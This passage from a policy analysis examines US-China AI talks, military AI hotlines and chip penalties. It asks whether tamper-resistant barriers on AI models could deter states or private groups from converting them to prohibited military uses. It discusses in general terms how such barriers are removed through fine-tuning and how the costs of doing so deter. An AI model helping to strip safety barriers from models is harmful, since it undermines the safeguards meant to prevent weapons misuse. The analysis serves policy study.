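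US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, wants either government to be able to alert the other promptly to a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Common tests might one day help settle whether someone had tampered with a model, though he didn't propose them for that purpose.

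It remains unclear whether the exchange due by November took place, although a report from Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said that both sides had confirmed a meeting for November 27 after several rounds of preparation in person and online.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appeared in no written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. The understanding also wouldn't cover what the agreement between A and B prohibits, because a commander could approve every strike that a prohibited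 target-selection model recommended.

The two militaries have their own communication channels. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and that another group discussed unsafe encounters at sea later that month. Officials were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents.

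A communication channel helps only if the other side answers. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins, wrote that no Chinese official wants to speak to the Americans in a crisis until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer.

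The same article describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University to set up a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation, before the other treated it as deliberate. Neither government has publicly endorsed the idea. The hotline could prevent a war over a malfunction, but it would also give A an easy way to deny responsibility for a violation. A record of A's statements and when they were made would help B only if later evidence contradicted them.

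The most obvious penalty the United States could impose is restricting China's access to chips, but it already does that for other reasons. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese organizations rent in data centers abroad. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says that Nvidia's H200 is the best chip China can still buy under license, and that China has ordered few. A threat to cut off the H200 would therefore deter China less than it might have a few years ago.

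A penalty deters a state only if the state can avoid it by complying. If the United States would restrict China's access to chips regardless of how China behaved, those restrictions add nothing to S. An agreement could solve this by offering a benefit, such as access to better chips, that the other side could withdraw after a violation. But those chips would also help the recipient train its own models, making it less dependent on models with barriers.

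### Where a barrier could still deter

A barrier has a better chance of deterring a smaller state. It may depend on foreign trade, security guarantees and rented computing, so other countries can impose a penalty that is large relative to what it hopes to gain. It may also be deterred by a conversion cost that a great power would hardly notice. In the table, raising that cost to 10 was enough by itself to deter a state that valued the system at 10. But the barrier would have to cost much more to overcome than any tested so far, and the state would have to lack a good substitute. A small state that fears invasion might also value a biological weapon at far more than the table's lower figures.

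Barriers that stop private groups might help even if they can't stop a government. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that more actors will be able to violate an agreement as the computation required falls. Each extra actor also gives A another party to blame. Suppose B traces a converted model to a server in A and thinks a government project and a private group are equally likely to be responsible. If a barrier would have stopped nine out of ten private groups but no government project, the odds that the government was responsible become ten to one, a probability of 91 percent instead of 50.

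Narrowing the list of suspects would help, but no published safeguard has reliably stopped capable private groups. If one group publishes a tool for removing a barrier, everyone else becomes a plausible suspect again. A could also hire a private group, and B would then have to prove who paid, even if it had ruled out amateurs.

Small improvements can add up if a barrier makes punishment more likely in several ways. In the original example, raising detection, deliberateness and timely punishment from 0.5 to 0.6 each reduces A's payoff from 74 to about 56, nearly as large a reduction as raising deliberateness alone to 0.9. A barrier that survived routine fine-tuning, required specialist recruits and took several months to overcome might have this effect. A would still violate at these values, so B would need other measures to deter it, such as inspections or a larger penalty.

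### How a barrier could backfire

A barrier could weaken an agreement if B trusted the barrier too much. Suppose it raises A's conversion cost from 1 to 10, and B responds by spending less on intelligence, which lowers the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.3. With the other two chances at 0.5 and V and S at 100, A's payoff from cheating rises from 74 to 75 despite the higher conversion cost. Politicians who want to present an agreement as safe may be especially tempted to treat a protected model as a verified one.

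Barriers may also push states toward unprotected models, whose conversion leaves no broken barrier as evidence. If B relied on that evidence, A's switch would undo the gain. Ordinary users might switch too, since a hospital that struggles to adapt a protected model can download an unprotected one. Developers who add barriers would then lose users to those who don't, and would have less reason to keep adding them unless the agreement required all developers to do so.

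The barrier also burdens the lawful users who stay. Safeguards can reduce a model's general ability, remove medical material that hospitals need, or prevent lawful fine-tuning. Suppose 10,000 organizations adapt a protected model and the barrier costs each of them an extra $1,000 in staff time. Together they would pay $10 million, while A would need at most a few hundred thousand dollars to overcome a barrier like those tested so far. The comparison would favor the barrier only if it reliably prevented a much larger harm, or if its designers could keep the burden on lawful users close to zero.
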